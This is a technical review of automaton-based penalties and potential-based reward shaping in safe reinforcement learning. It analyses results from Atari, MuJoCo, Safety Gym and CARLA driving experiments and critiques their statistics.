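Φ(q) = violations after visiting q / visits to q

For example, if the automaton has been in a state 200 times and 60 of those visits led to a violation, the potential is 0.3. The designer has to decide how long after a visit a violation still counts. Without a limit, almost every visit in a long episode with a careless agent would eventually be followed by a violation, and all potentials would be close to 1.

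The table compares the two potentials for the dithering automaton when the vehicle steers at random. For the simpler potential, a visit counts if a violation occurs before the automaton next returns to its start state. The baseline is again 40 steps.

| Automaton state | Expected steps to a violation | Potential from expected time | Potential from share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
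| L or R | 58.5 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| LR or RL | 54 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| LRL or RLR | 40.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

In state LRL, the next random move completes the pattern with probability 1/3. The expected time is still 40.5 steps because it averages this immediate danger with the long wait that follows if the vehicle makes another move. The potential therefore rises by only 0.14 between the start state and LRL, compared with 0.31 for the share of visits.

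The expected-time potential differs even less between states once the agent has learned to zigzag constantly. A violation is then 4 steps away from the start state and 1 step away from LRL, which gives potentials of 0.93 and 0.98. With a baseline of 40 steps, the formula rates every state of a four-step pattern as about equally dangerous. It suits rules whose automaton states lie further apart in time, such as Quint and colleagues' proximity rule for Safety Gym, which has ten levels for how close the nearest hazard is.

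### Potentials that change during training

The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, but Quint and colleagues estimate theirs from the current policy's behaviour and update it between episodes. As the agent stops breaking the rule, the expected time to a violation grows and the warnings weaken.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that a changing potential is still safe if the added term is

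F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. When the agent leaves a state, it must lose the same potential that it gained on arrival, even if a newer estimate has become available since. Otherwise the two don't cancel. Quint and colleagues meet this condition by keeping the potential fixed within each episode. A multiplier λ that changes only between episodes does no harm either, since it just rescales the potential.

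Devlin and Kudenko tested the result in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a cell, the cell received a new random potential between 0 and 50, so the added rewards kept changing. In another version, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from it. They ran each version 100 times, with 1,000 episodes per run. The agents learned the 41-step route in both versions, but more slowly than without the added rewards.

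The guarantee covers what the agent eventually learns, not how quickly. Early in training, an automaton potential is estimated from a handful of violations by a policy that will soon change, and a poor estimate may slow the agent down. The proof also sums rewards over a whole episode. But an algorithm that updates its estimates one step at a time combines the current potential with values it learned under older ones, so a sudden change in the potential can temporarily distort those estimates.

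Wiewiora proved in 2003 that a fixed potential is equivalent to giving the agent different initial estimates of its action values. For the steering agent, this would mean starting with lower estimates in states close to a violation. Devlin and Kudenko show that no choice of initial estimates can reproduce the effect of a changing potential, which influences the agent's exploration throughout training.

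### When the episode ends

The added terms sum to an expression that includes γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If both are one step away, the agent compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ and wrongly chooses the state with a reward of 0 whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

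The same thing can happen with the steering agent. Suppose the track ends after three rows with markers in lanes 2, 3 and 2, and the vehicle starts in lane 3. Left, right, left collects all three and violates nothing. However, the episode ends with the automaton in state LRL, so the agent never gets its refund. If LRL has a potential of 0.933 and the start state 0.001, then with λ = 2, β = 1 and no discounting, the path is worth

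3 − 2 × (0.933 − 0.001) ≈ 1.14

The sequence left, right, straight collects only two markers but returns the automaton to its start state, so it is worth 2. The agent skips a harmless marker to avoid a penalty for a violation that could no longer happen.

Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends, even if a time limit ends it. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. In the example, both paths then gain the same 0.002, and the agent collects the third marker. Quint and colleagues' formula doesn't produce this zero by itself, because Φ is positive for any finite expected time. In a long episode, the leftover potential mainly affects decisions near the end, because discounting makes it negligible for earlier ones.

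### A limit on the shaped cost

The theorem concerns an agent that maximises a single sum of rewards. A constrained problem also compares the total cost with a limit d, and adding a potential to the cost changes that total. Over an endless episode, the discounted cost becomes

J_c′ = J_c − βΦ(q₀)

Policies keep the same ranking by cost, but a policy that satisfies J_c′ ≤ d may have a true cost of up to d + βΦ(q₀). With d = 0.1, β = 1 and Φ(q₀) = 0.35, the agent could break the rule more than four times as often as the designer intended.

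The error is larger when the designer adds up costs without discounting but keeps γ = 0.99 in the potential term. Each step then subtracts about 1% of the current potential from the total. If the potential averages 0.5 over 1,000 steps, this lowers the total by about 5, so an agent with 30 violations appears to meet a limit of 25.

The designer can avoid both errors by training on the dense cost but comparing the original cost with the limit. Quint and colleagues report violations as Safety Gym counts them. This matters because adding the potential makes the automaton's total differ from that count.

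Achiam and colleagues shape the cost conservatively by applying the limit to an upper bound on it, so a policy that keeps the bound below d also keeps the true cost below d. This also smooths out sparse costs, but it tightens the limit and may exclude policies the designer would have accepted.

Another option is to add the potential to the reward and leave the cost unchanged. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) keeps safety rules as constraints and uses a potential only for reaching the target and for comfort. If the potential terms cancel, every policy's return shifts by the same amount and its cost stays the same, so the best permitted policy is still the best. But the potential then gives the agent no warning before it breaks a rule such as the one against dithering.

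### Shaping from a specification against hand-designed rewards

There are proofs that potentials do no harm, but evidence that they help in practice is harder to find. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most reports of faster learning come from grid worlds and other small problems, while successful work on robots has mostly used simpler, direct reward terms. In Safety Gym, Quint and colleagues' dense cost improved results only when the penalty was small.

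*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) compares a potential derived from written rules with rewards that experts designed by hand. The results show whether a designer can replace hand-tuned weights with a specification. They don't test warnings about longer sequences, because the method, HPRS, doesn't use an automaton and its rules concern the current state and controls.

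The designer sorts the rules into safety, target and comfort. For a car that must complete a lap, the safety rule is not to hit a wall, the target is to finish the lap, and five comfort rules cover matters such as speed and smooth control. Each rule gets a score between 0 and 1, and safety scores can only be 0 or 1. The potential Ψ is the sum of all the scores, after multiplying each one by the scores of every more important rule. Suppose the car is safe, has a target score of 0.5 and satisfies two comfort rules completely and the others not at all. Its potential is

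1 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 2.5

If the car hits a wall, the safety score is 0, which makes the whole potential 0, and comfort then counts for nothing. Otherwise, comfort counts for more as the car gets closer to its target.

Berducci and colleagues trained agents with the SAC algorithm on five simulated tasks, using ten random seeds for each task, and evaluated each policy on 50 episodes. Besides the expert rewards, they tested a weighted sum of the rules, with the largest weight on safety, and TLTL, which scores complete episodes against a single temporal-logic formula for the whole task. The table shows the share of episodes in which the agent followed the safety rules and reached its target.

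| Task | Expert reward | HPRS | Weighted sum | TLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a lap | 74% | 73% | 75% | 32% |
| Follow another car | 97% | 99% | 81% | 12% |
| Land a spacecraft near an obstacle | 72% | 91% | 91% | 0% |
| Walk on two legs, flat ground | 99% | 96% | 43% | 45% |
| Walk on two legs, holes and obstacles | 29% | 85% | 3% | 0% |

HPRS was far better than the expert reward on the hardest walking task and roughly equal to it on three others. On the lap task, the totals were similar, but the car trained on the expert reward broke the safety rule in 26% of episodes, compared with 3% for HPRS, whose failures were mostly unfinished laps. Berducci and colleagues note that the comparison depends on the training budget, so the expert rewards might have caught up with longer training.

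TLTL also starts from a formal specification, yet it did much worse than the expert rewards on every task, so a specification is not an advantage in itself. Berducci and colleagues attribute the difference partly to HPRS's feedback at every step and partly to the masking that can occur in a single formula when one requirement dominates the others.

It is less clear that HPRS works as a pure potential. Berducci and colleagues argue that it preserves the best policy in undiscounted episodes, but Grześ's analysis requires a final potential of zero, which their formula does not enforce. The added rewards over an episode therefore sum to Ψ(s_N) − Ψ(s₀). On the lap task, the final potential is 0 after a crash and up to 7 after a comfortable lap, while the task's reward for finishing is 1. They also trained with γ = 0.99 but left γ out of the potential term, which in effect adds about 1% of the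 potential to the reward at every step.

The comfort results fit this explanation. When Berducci and colleagues removed the comfort rules from the lap task, the share of steps with smooth control fell from 70% to 32%. The task's own reward does not depend on smoothness, so a true potential would have given the agent no lasting reason to drive more smoothly. Incomplete training could also explain part of the effect, but some of HPRS's advantage probably comes from changing what the agent is rewarded for. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) revised the theory in *HPRS* and extended the tests to eight tasks. They again found that HPRS performed competitively without manually tuned weights, and that agents ignored comfort rules that conflicted with safety or the target.

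## What did automaton penalties achieve in games and simulated robots?

Quint and colleagues tested automaton penalties on Atari games, robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and Safety Gym. Violations fell sharply in most tests. However, the agents without an automaton usually had no penalty, and the best penalty coefficient differed from task to task.

| Tasks | Training algorithm | Penalty coefficient λ | Training |
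|---|---|---|---|
| Three Atari games | DQN | 0, 0.001, 0.0025, 0.005 or 0.01 | 10 million steps, at least 15 runs per setting |
| Two MuJoCo robots | PPO | 0, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 | 1 million steps, 20 runs per setting |
| Twelve Safety Gym tasks | PPO | Lagrange multiplier, limit of 25 | settings from the benchmark's own study |

DQN learns a value for each action and normally picks the one with the highest value. PPO adjusts the policy directly, in small steps.

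The study has two versions, with the same MuJoCo results in both. The 2019 version used penalties of 1 to 1,000 on the Atari games too, and its agents played poorly, scoring about 27 points in Breakout without a penalty. In the 2020 version, Quint and colleagues used much smaller penalties on Atari, and the unpenalised agent scored 272 in Breakout.

### Small penalties in Atari games

In the 2020 version, the penalised agents also observed the automaton's state, and the baseline agents had neither the penalty nor the state. For each game and rule, the table shows the setting that produced the fewest violations. The arrows run from the baseline to the penalised agent.

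| Game and rule | λ | Violations per 100 steps | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, over-actuation | 0.001 | 13.59 → 0.45 | 272 → 297 |
| Breakout, dithering | 0.001 | 0.12 → 0.0008 | 272 → 264 |
| Breakout, paddle far from ball | 0.0025 | 13.40 → 6.15 | 272 → 315 |
| Seaquest, over-actuation | 0.01 | 9.74 → 2.71 | 2,250 → 1,859 |
| Seaquest, dithering | 0.01 | 1.61 → 0.081 | 2,250 → 1,609 |
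| Space Invaders, over-actuation | 0.01 | 10.88 → 5.39 | 605 → 599 |
| Space Invaders, dithering | 0.01 | 0.53 → 0 | 605 → 595 |
| Space Invaders, bullet too close | 0.005 | 0 → 0 | 605 → 629 |

Dithering in Breakout fell from about once every 830 steps to once every 125,000. Over-actuation in the same game fell by a factor of 30 with a penalty coefficient of only 0.001. At the baseline's rate of violations, that penalty subtracts about 0.014 points per 100 steps, during which the agent scores about 14 points. A penalty that small should only change behaviour that gains the agent almost nothing, such as pushing the paddle against a wall. In Space Invaders, a penalty ten times as large only halved over-actuation, perhaps because long moves in one direction are more useful there.

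The largest available penalty led to the fewest violations in four of these eight cases, although Quint and colleagues conclude that it is generally the best choice for reducing them. In Breakout, the smallest non-zero penalty led to the fewest violations under both sequence rules.

They also suggest that episode rewards fell only because episodes became shorter, since the reward per step did not decrease. That fits the results for Breakout and Space Invaders, but in Seaquest the reward per step fell from 0.96 to about 0.75 under both rules, so the agents there did play worse.

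Choosing the setting with the highest reward instead often gives up most of the safety benefit. In Breakout, the best-scoring agent under the dithering rule earned 302 points but dithered 0.11 times per 100 steps, barely less than the baseline. In Seaquest, the best-scoring agent under the same rule dithered 1.58 times per 100 steps, against 1.61 for the baseline, and earned less reward than the baseline.

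For over-actuation in Space Invaders, the best-scoring agent is listed at 29 violations per 100 steps, nearly three times the baseline rate. The 29 may be a misprint, because if the automaton resets after each violation, every violation takes at least four steps, and at most 25 can occur in 100 steps.

### Penalties with and without the automaton's state

The 2020 Atari results combine the effect of the penalty with the effect of observing the automaton. The 2019 version separates the two by including agents that received the penalty but did not observe the automaton's state. The table shows violations per episode with a penalty of 10.

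| Game and rule | No penalty | Penalty only | Penalty and last ten actions | Penalty and automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, over-actuation | 60.82 | 4.85 | 4.55 | 0.23 |
| Breakout, dithering | 68.37 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Space Invaders, over-actuation | 99.36 | 16.81 | 6.18 | 0.64 |
| Space Invaders, dithering | 3.39 | 2.18 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Seaquest, over-actuation | 57.69 | 14.56 | 4.67 | 0.75 |
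| Seaquest, dithering | 6.13 | 3.45 | 1.29 | 0.93 |

The penalty alone reduced dithering by 36% in Space Invaders and 44% in Seaquest. When the agent also observed the automaton's state, the reductions were 90% and 85%. We would expect this difference from the example of the parked cart. The agents without the state probably still had some information about the past, because DQN agents for Atari usually receive the last four frames and can infer some of their recent moves.

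Agents that observed their last ten actions broke the rules more often than agents that observed the automaton's state, even though those actions contain nearly all the information needed for these rules. An agent given a list of actions must learn to recognise the forbidden pattern, whereas the automaton's state already tracks it.

These results are for the one-hot encoding. With the three-number embedding, the Seaquest agent earned somewhat more reward but over-actuated 12.03 times per episode, up from 0.75 with the one-hot encoding. The embedding gives neighbouring states similar values, so the network may have had trouble distinguishing two moves in a row from three.

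Observing the automaton's state did not clearly reduce the reward. In five of the six cases, agents with the one-hot state earned roughly as much as agents with only the penalty. In the sixth, dithering in Seaquest, they earned 1,311, compared with 633 for the penalty-only agents. The standard deviations in Seaquest were often more than half the average, so small differences in reward mean little.

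The Breakout baselines need similar caution. The average of 68.37 dithering violations has a standard deviation of 532, so much of it must come from a few episodes in which the agent went back and forth for a very long time. Almost any penalty that prevented those episodes would seem very effective.

### Penalties from 1 to 1,000

For agents that observed the automaton's state, raising the penalty from 1 to 1,000 did little to reduce violations further in most cases:

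| Game and rule | Violations, λ = 1 | Violations, λ = 1,000 | Reward, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, over-actuation | 0.33 | 0.23 | 24.4 | 3.0 |
| Breakout, dithering | 0.16 | 0.15 | 28.0 | 5.4 |
| Space Invaders, over-actuation | 0.93 | 0.64 | 249 | 235 |
| Space Invaders, dithering | 0.34 | 0.33 | 224 | 259 |
| Seaquest, over-actuation | 0.99 | 0.10 | 971 | 1,108 |
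| Seaquest, dithering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1,291 | 1,354 |

A penalty of 1,000 ruined the agent's play in Breakout but did no visible harm in the other two games, so a designer could not safely have reused a coefficient from Seaquest in Breakout. A penalty of 1 worked reasonably well in all three games. Designers therefore had a fairly wide choice of coefficients, as long as the agent observed the automaton and they started with a small penalty.

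Quint and colleagues report in an appendix that the best coefficient also changed with the replay method, which is how DQN stores past steps and samples them for learning. A designer who changes how the agent learns may therefore have to tune the penalty again, even if the game and the rule stay the same.

### Half-Cheetah and Reacher

The two-legged runner Half-Cheetah had to avoid dithering in each of its six joints. This task had no such forgiving range. Every agent in this table except the baseline observed the automaton's state and trained on the dense cost, which adds small penalties before a violation.

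| Agent | Reward per episode | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,555 | 82.8 |
| λ = 0 | 1,459 | 80.6 |
| λ = 1 | 2,055 | 73.1 |
| λ = 10 | 2,524 | 62.3 |
| λ = 100 | 1,495 | 43.3 |
| λ = 1,000 | 639 | 16.7 |

With λ = 10, the robot earned 62% more reward than the baseline and committed 25% fewer violations. With λ = 1,000, violations fell by 80%, but reward fell by more than half. Without a penalty (λ = 0), observing the automaton had almost no effect.

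Quint and colleagues suggest that a moderate penalty steers exploration away from useless behaviour. That would explain how a penalty can increase the reward it is subtracted from. The size of the gain is uncertain, since the standard deviation was over 430 for both λ = 1 and λ = 10.

The result for λ = 1,000 reflects a failure of training as well as a trade-off between safety and reward. At 16.7 violations per episode, the penalties came to about 16,700, compared with a reward of 639. A robot that held the force on each joint constant would never have dithered and would have scored far better on the quantity that the agent was trained to maximise, but training failed to find even this simple solution. One possible reason is that PPO tries out random variations of each action. The rule counts every change of sign, however small, so noise around zero can itself cause violations.

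According to the 2019 version, the reported figures for the robots are averages over the 100 episodes with the greatest total reward, following the practice of the software library that the experimenters used. The violation counts also come from these episodes, so a typical episode may have had more or fewer violations.

Reacher, the simulated arm with two joints, had to avoid using too much total force over three steps. A penalty of 10 again worked best. Compared with the baseline, it cut violations from 0.61 per episode to zero and improved the reward from −6.55 to −5.28. With a penalty of 1,000, the reward dropped to −13.44. The exact force limit is unclear, because it is 0.8 in the 2019 version and 4.0 in the 2020 version, with identical results.

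A second rule for Reacher set the limit according to the arm's distance from its target. By the end of training the baseline no longer broke this rule, yet the penalty affected the reward, which was −4.75 with λ = 100 and −11.40 with λ = 1,000. Quint and colleagues take this as further evidence that a penalty influences exploration. The agent may break the rule early in training and adapt to the penalties, even if it would have stopped breaking the rule without them. The best λ for this rule was ten times the best λ for the first.

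### Twelve tasks in Safety Gym

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot called Point or Car has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box without touching hazards. Two groups of agents trained with a penalty weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, and one group also observed the automaton's state. This comparison is fairer than in the 2020 Atari tests because both groups had a penalty.

The next table gives each result as a percentage of the result for an agent trained without constraints. The value before each arrow is for agents without the automaton's state, and the value after it is for agents with it. Final violations and return are averages over the last 25 episodes, while training cost is the total over all of training.

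| Task | Return | Final violations | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal1 | 91.8 → 75.0 | 92.5 → 42.7 | 50.3 → 28.1 |
| Point-Goal2 | 2.1 → 19.5 | 6.2 → 8.3 | 15.5 → 7.8 |
| Point-Button1 | 34.3 → 25.2 | 29.6 → 12.9 | 21.8 → 12.8 |
| Point-Button2 | 16.6 → 25.1 | 25.5 → 13.0 | 11.8 → 14.1 |
| Point-Push1 | 69.2 → 54.9 | 49.6 → 4.2 | 54.3 → 6.1 |
| Point-Push2 | 67.0 → 93.8 | 29.5 → 17.3 | 25.8 → 14.8 |
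| Car-Goal1 | 80.3 → 82.5 | 47.5 → 29.5 | 44.5 → 28.4 |
| Car-Goal2 | 2.1 → 0.5 | 4.6 → 1.1 | 10.8 → 7.9 |
| Car-Button1 | 1.8 → 2.2 | 3.9 → 8.3 | 11.8 → 7.1 |
| Car-Button2 | 0.9 → 3.1 | 0.9 → 14.7 | 7.8 → 7.6 |
| Car-Push1 | 88.2 → 73.7 | 38.7 → 3.2 | 42.0 → 6.9 |
| Car-Push2 | 2.5 → 25.6 | 11.5 → 8.6 | 20.2 → 12.4 |

The clearest effect of adding the automaton's state to the agents' input was a lower training cost on 11 of the 12 tasks. The cost typically fell by about 40%, and by almost 90% on Point-Push1. Quint and colleagues noticed that agents with the extra input performed worse at first, while the network was still learning to interpret it, but soon overtook the others.

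Quint and colleagues say that their method "strictly dominates the baseline in 6 of 12 environments", which means that it is at least as good on both cost and return and better on at least one. The count of six is correct if "cost" means training cost. If it means violations at the end of training, the count is four: Point-Button2, Point-Push2, Car-Goal1 and Car-Push2. Only the last three improved on all three measures (return, training cost and final violations). The six also include Car-Button2, where final violations were 16 times as high with the automaton's state as without it. The agents without the state did not dominate on any task by either count.

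The agents only had to stay within a limit of 25, so fewer violations are not always better here. On Car-Push1, the agents with the state had less than a tenth of the other group's final violations but also a lower return, so they may have been more careful than necessary. The percentages do not show which agents met the limit.

These tests also provide little evidence about rules that depend on a sequence of events. A robot breaks the rule by touching a hazard, which depends only on its current position. The automaton tracks only the distance to the nearest hazard, which the robot's sensors already provide. The improvement must therefore come from giving the network a simple summary of the danger rather than a memory it lacked. A hand-written formula could compute the same summary.

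### When the dense cost helped

Quint and colleagues also tested fixed penalties of different sizes in Safety Gym and plotted the return against the cost. Letting the agent observe the automaton's state improved this trade-off at every penalty size in the tasks they show. The dense cost increased the return at a given cost only when the penalty was small, where both return and cost were high. Combining the two methods produced the same pattern.

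The dense cost did not help at large penalties, where the early caution they cause should be worst, so these results do not support using it to offset that caution.

The dense cost seldom gave the best results for short sequences in Atari either. It was used in only one of the six settings that minimised over-actuation or dithering, and in two of the six that maximised reward under those rules. This is consistent with the small differences in potential between the states of a four-step pattern. The MuJoCo table cannot show whether the dense cost helps, because all of its penalised agents used it.

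### What the comparisons can show

Training with a penalty caused the large drops in violations. A fall from 13.59 to 0.45 violations per 100 steps is too large to plausibly be due to chance. But the baseline agents in that comparison had no incentive to avoid over-actuation, so a penalty from any source might have had the same effect.

The increases in reward are less certain, because Quint and colleagues chose the best setting for each game and rule after seeing the results. They tried four non-zero coefficients, each with and without the dense cost, so the penalised agents had eight attempts and the baseline had one. In Seaquest, the baseline's reward has a standard deviation of 648, which over 15 runs means a standard error of about 167. If none of the eight settings made any difference, the best of them would still beat their true average by about 240 points through luck. The actual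 gain under the over-actuation rule, when the setting was chosen for reward, was 89 points.

None of the experiments included a hand-written penalty for the behaviour that the automaton penalized. Comparing the automaton with a formula that penalized the agent on the same steps would test nothing, so an informative experiment would compare the automaton penalty with the penalty on squared changes in action. Each agent would have to observe whatever its penalty depends on, and both coefficients would need equal tuning.

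The 2019 comparison between agents with and without the automaton's state is therefore the best evidence in the study for the value of an automaton. The penalty was the same for both, and the agent with the state broke the rule less often in all six cases. However, the comparison shows only that the right memory helps, and a hand-written counter could also supply that memory.

### Later experiments

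*Saute RL* also found that agents need to observe what their penalty depends on. Its agents observe their remaining safety budget, which is how much more cost they may incur before breaking the limit. In an ablation, which removes one component at a time, agents without this input did much worse at their task and incurred far less cost than allowed. They were too careful, whereas the Atari agents without the automaton's state broke the rule too often. Removing the input made little difference on a pendulum task.

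*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) tested rules over longer stretches of behaviour. One rule limited the hopping robot's average vertical speed over recent steps. Another forbade a robot to spend more than three of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. To check the second rule, an automaton that tracks which of the previous 19 steps were outside needs 1,160 states plus a violation state, while ordinary code needs only a list of 20 entries. The agents in these tests had to learn the rules from labelled examples, so the results do not show how well either kind of penalty would have worked.

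Goodall and Belardinelli returned to Seaquest in 2026 with rules that depend on events in the game. One rule, with an automaton of 31 states, requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Another requires it to surface only with a diver on board, and never to run out of oxygen or be hit. Even an unconstrained agent rarely broke the second rule, because following the rule closely resembles playing well. A low violation rate is therefore weak evidence that a safety method works unless an unconstrained agent breaks the rule often.

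The agents did not receive the automaton's state as an input. They used DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of the game with a built-in memory, and this model was trained to predict violations. The memory can learn to track what the automaton would have recorded, so state augmentation is less important for agents with a good memory. The automaton is still needed during training to label the violations.

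Goodall and Belardinelli compared their method, which overrides dangerous actions, with a Lagrangian method in Seaquest, averaging over five runs. Their method earned more reward and kept violations low under both rules. On a set of smaller tasks, they also included an agent with a fixed penalty coefficient, which they treated as a setting to tune. As a group, the alternatives were less consistently safe, and those that met the safety requirement often earned less reward. All the methods took their costs from the same formal rules, so the experiments compare ways of enforcing an automaton's rule but don't test automaton penalties against hand-written ones.

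## What did automaton penalties achieve in simulated driving?

Automaton penalties reduced a simulated car's collisions but did not help it reach its destination more often. The rule that reduced collisions most needs no memory, so a hand-written penalty would have had the same effect. These results come from Bienhoff's 2020 master's thesis, which applied Quint and colleagues' design in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

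### The task and the reward

The car had to drive to a destination in a simulated town. It received commands to turn left, turn right or go straight at the next intersection. Each episode ended in success, a collision or a timeout, with the time limit set to the time needed to drive the best route at 10 km/h. There were 100 routes and six weather conditions, two of which appeared only in testing.

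At each step, the agent received an image from a forward-facing camera, the navigation command, and measurements such as speed and position. It chose one of seven steering positions, from sharp left to sharp right, and one of seven throttle or brake settings. The inputs that Bienhoff lists do not include the previous steering command. The reward was

r = −(dₜ − dₜ₋₁) + 0.18(vₜ − vₜ₋₁) − 0.00002(cₜ − cₜ₋₁) − 2(lₜ − lₜ₋₁)

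where d is the remaining distance in metres, v the speed, c the collision damage and l the share of the car outside its lane. Each term is a change from one step to the next, so most of the changes cancel over an episode, as in potential-based shaping. Without discounting, the return is roughly the number of metres by which the car has approached its goal, adjusted for damage and for its final speed and lane position. A car that swerves out of its lane loses reward on the way out and regains it on the way back, so this reward gives the agent little reason to drive steadily.

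Bienhoff subtracted a penalty, λ, from the reward whenever the automaton entered a violation state. A λ of 1 cancels the reward for about one metre of progress. Each agent trained under a single rule, with λ set to 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 or 10, and with or without state augmentation. Bienhoff did ten training runs for each setting and tested every agent after 1 million and 2 million steps.

### Three rules about steering

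The Strict Turn rule forbids steering right when the command is to turn left, and the reverse. Its automaton has two states:

| Current state | Any other steering | Steering against a turn command |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | **Violation** |
| Violation | Start | **Violation** |

The two rows are identical, so the automaton's next state doesn't depend on its current one, and the automaton has no memory. A one-line formula that subtracts λ whenever the steering opposes the command would penalise the same steps. The agent already observes the command, so it gains nothing from also observing the automaton's state.

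Loose Turn allows one slight movement in the wrong direction, but not two in a row, and no moderate or sharp ones. The automaton has five states because it has separate versions of "slight error" and "violation" for left and right. The table merges them:

| Current state | No error | Slight error | Moderate or sharp error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | Slight error | **Violation** |
| Slight error | Start | **Violation** | **Violation** |
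| Violation | Start | Start | Start |

The Dithering rule ignores the navigation command and adds up swings from side to side. The translation function numbers the steering positions from −3 (sharp left) to 3 (sharp right), and the automaton's nine states run from −4 to 4. If the car keeps steering to the same side, the new state is just the steering number. If it changes sides, the automaton subtracts the old state from the steering number and caps the result at 4 in either direction. A state of 4 or −4 is a violation. These are the transitions from zero and the positive states, and the negative states mirror them:

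| Current state | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | **−4** | −3 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | **−4** | **−4** | −3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | **−4** | **−4** | **−4** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | **−4** | **−4** | **−4** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

One entry in the thesis's table breaks this symmetry by treating a moderate left followed by a slight left as a violation. This is probably a misprint. If the code contained the same error, it would have penalized the agent for easing out of a left turn but not out of a right turn.

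Suppose the command is to turn left and the car wavers. The three automata respond to the same six steps as follows:

| Step | Steering | Strict Turn | Loose Turn | Dithering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slight right | **Violation** | Slight error | 1 |
| 2 | Slight right | **Violation** | **Violation** | 1 |
| 3 | Slight left | Start | Start | −2 |
| 4 | Slight right | **Violation** | Slight error | 3 |
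| 5 | Slight left | Start | Start | **−4** |
| 6 | Straight | Start | Start | 0 |

Four slight swings in alternating directions trigger a Dithering violation, and so do two moderate ones. A single straight step resets the total, so this rule has the same loophole as the earlier dithering automaton. Whether a step breaks the rule depends on at most the last four steering commands, so a designer could also write this penalty by hand.

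The rules differ in how often they penalise the same mistake. If the car keeps steering slightly the wrong way, Strict Turn penalises every step, but Loose Turn penalises only every third step because its automaton resets after a violation.

### Fewer collisions, more timeouts

The table compares agents without a penalty to agents with some of the best settings for each rule. The last column gives the reduction in collisions and its standard error, calculated from the spread of the ten runs.

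| Rule and setting | Steps | Success | Timeout | Collision | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 million | 26.1% | 17.1% | 56.8% | |
| Strict Turn, λ = 1, with state | 1 million | 26.9% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 10.8 ± 3.3 |
| No penalty | 2 million | 26.8% | 15.7% | 57.5% | |
| Strict Turn, λ = 10, without state | 2 million | 25.5% | 30.1% | 44.4% | 13.1 ± 4.7 |
| Strict Turn, λ = 2, without state | 2 million | 26.6% | 24.5% | 48.9% | 8.6 ± 2.7 |
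| Loose Turn, λ = 10, with state | 2 million | 26.1% | 23.5% | 50.5% | 7.0 ± 2.5 |
| Dithering, λ = 2, with state | 2 million | 26.7% | 20.0% | 53.3% | 4.2 ± 2.5 |

Episodes that no longer ended in a collision timed out instead. In several settings, all ten runs had a success rate of 27.0%. Nearly every agent probably completed the same easy routes and failed on the rest, so the penalties had little chance to change the success rate.

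A timeout is better than a crash, but an agent can also achieve a low collision rate by hardly moving. One of the ten agents trained with Loose Turn, λ = 1 and state augmentation learned to do this. After 1 million steps, it timed out in 94% of episodes, collided in 4% and succeeded in 2%. Including this run lowers the average collision rate for that setting from 59.3% to 53.8%. The other nine agents therefore did worse than the baseline on average.

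Bienhoff doesn't report how often the cars swerved or broke any of the three rules, so we can't tell whether the Dithering penalty reduced dithering. An agent might steer much more smoothly and still crash as often, for example because it fails to brake.

### How much of the reduction is luck?

With three rules, five penalties, two kinds of input and two test dates, there were 60 chances to find a good result. Averaging all ten settings for each rule avoids the bias from picking the best one. These are the average reductions in collisions, in percentage points, with standard errors that treat all runs as independent:

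| Rule | After 1 million steps | After 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Turn | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 4.6 ± 2.2 |
| Loose Turn | 1.0 ± 1.2 | 3.5 ± 2.1 |
| Dithering | 1.2 ± 0.8 | 2.2 ± 2.1 |

Only Strict Turn reduced collisions by more than two standard errors on average, and its average reduction was much smaller than the reductions in its best settings. If all ten Strict Turn settings had the same true effect of 3.5 points after 1 million steps, chance would make the best one appear to reduce collisions by about 9 points, not far from the 10.8 points observed. After 2 million steps, the agents in that best setting collided in 54.0% of episodes, a reduction of only 3.5 points. The most consistent setting was Strict Turn with λ = 2 and no state augmentation, which reduced collisions by 8.6 points at both points in training.

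Dithering generally had smaller effects than Strict Turn, but they varied less across settings. After 2 million steps, its ten settings had collision rates between 53.3% and 57.2%, compared with 44.4% to 57.8% for Strict Turn. All ten were below the baseline's 57.5%, but because they share that baseline, this is weaker evidence than ten independent comparisons would be. The baseline has a standard error of 2 points, so a baseline rate that was high by chance would make all ten look good.

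State augmentation showed no clear benefit for Loose Turn or Dithering, although it should matter for both and had clearly reduced violations in the Atari tests. Averaged over the five penalties, it reduced collisions with Dithering by 1.3 points after 1 million steps and increased them by 0.4 points after 2 million, with standard errors of about 1 point. The automaton's state may still have helped the agents follow the rules, since collisions are only indirectly related to violations.

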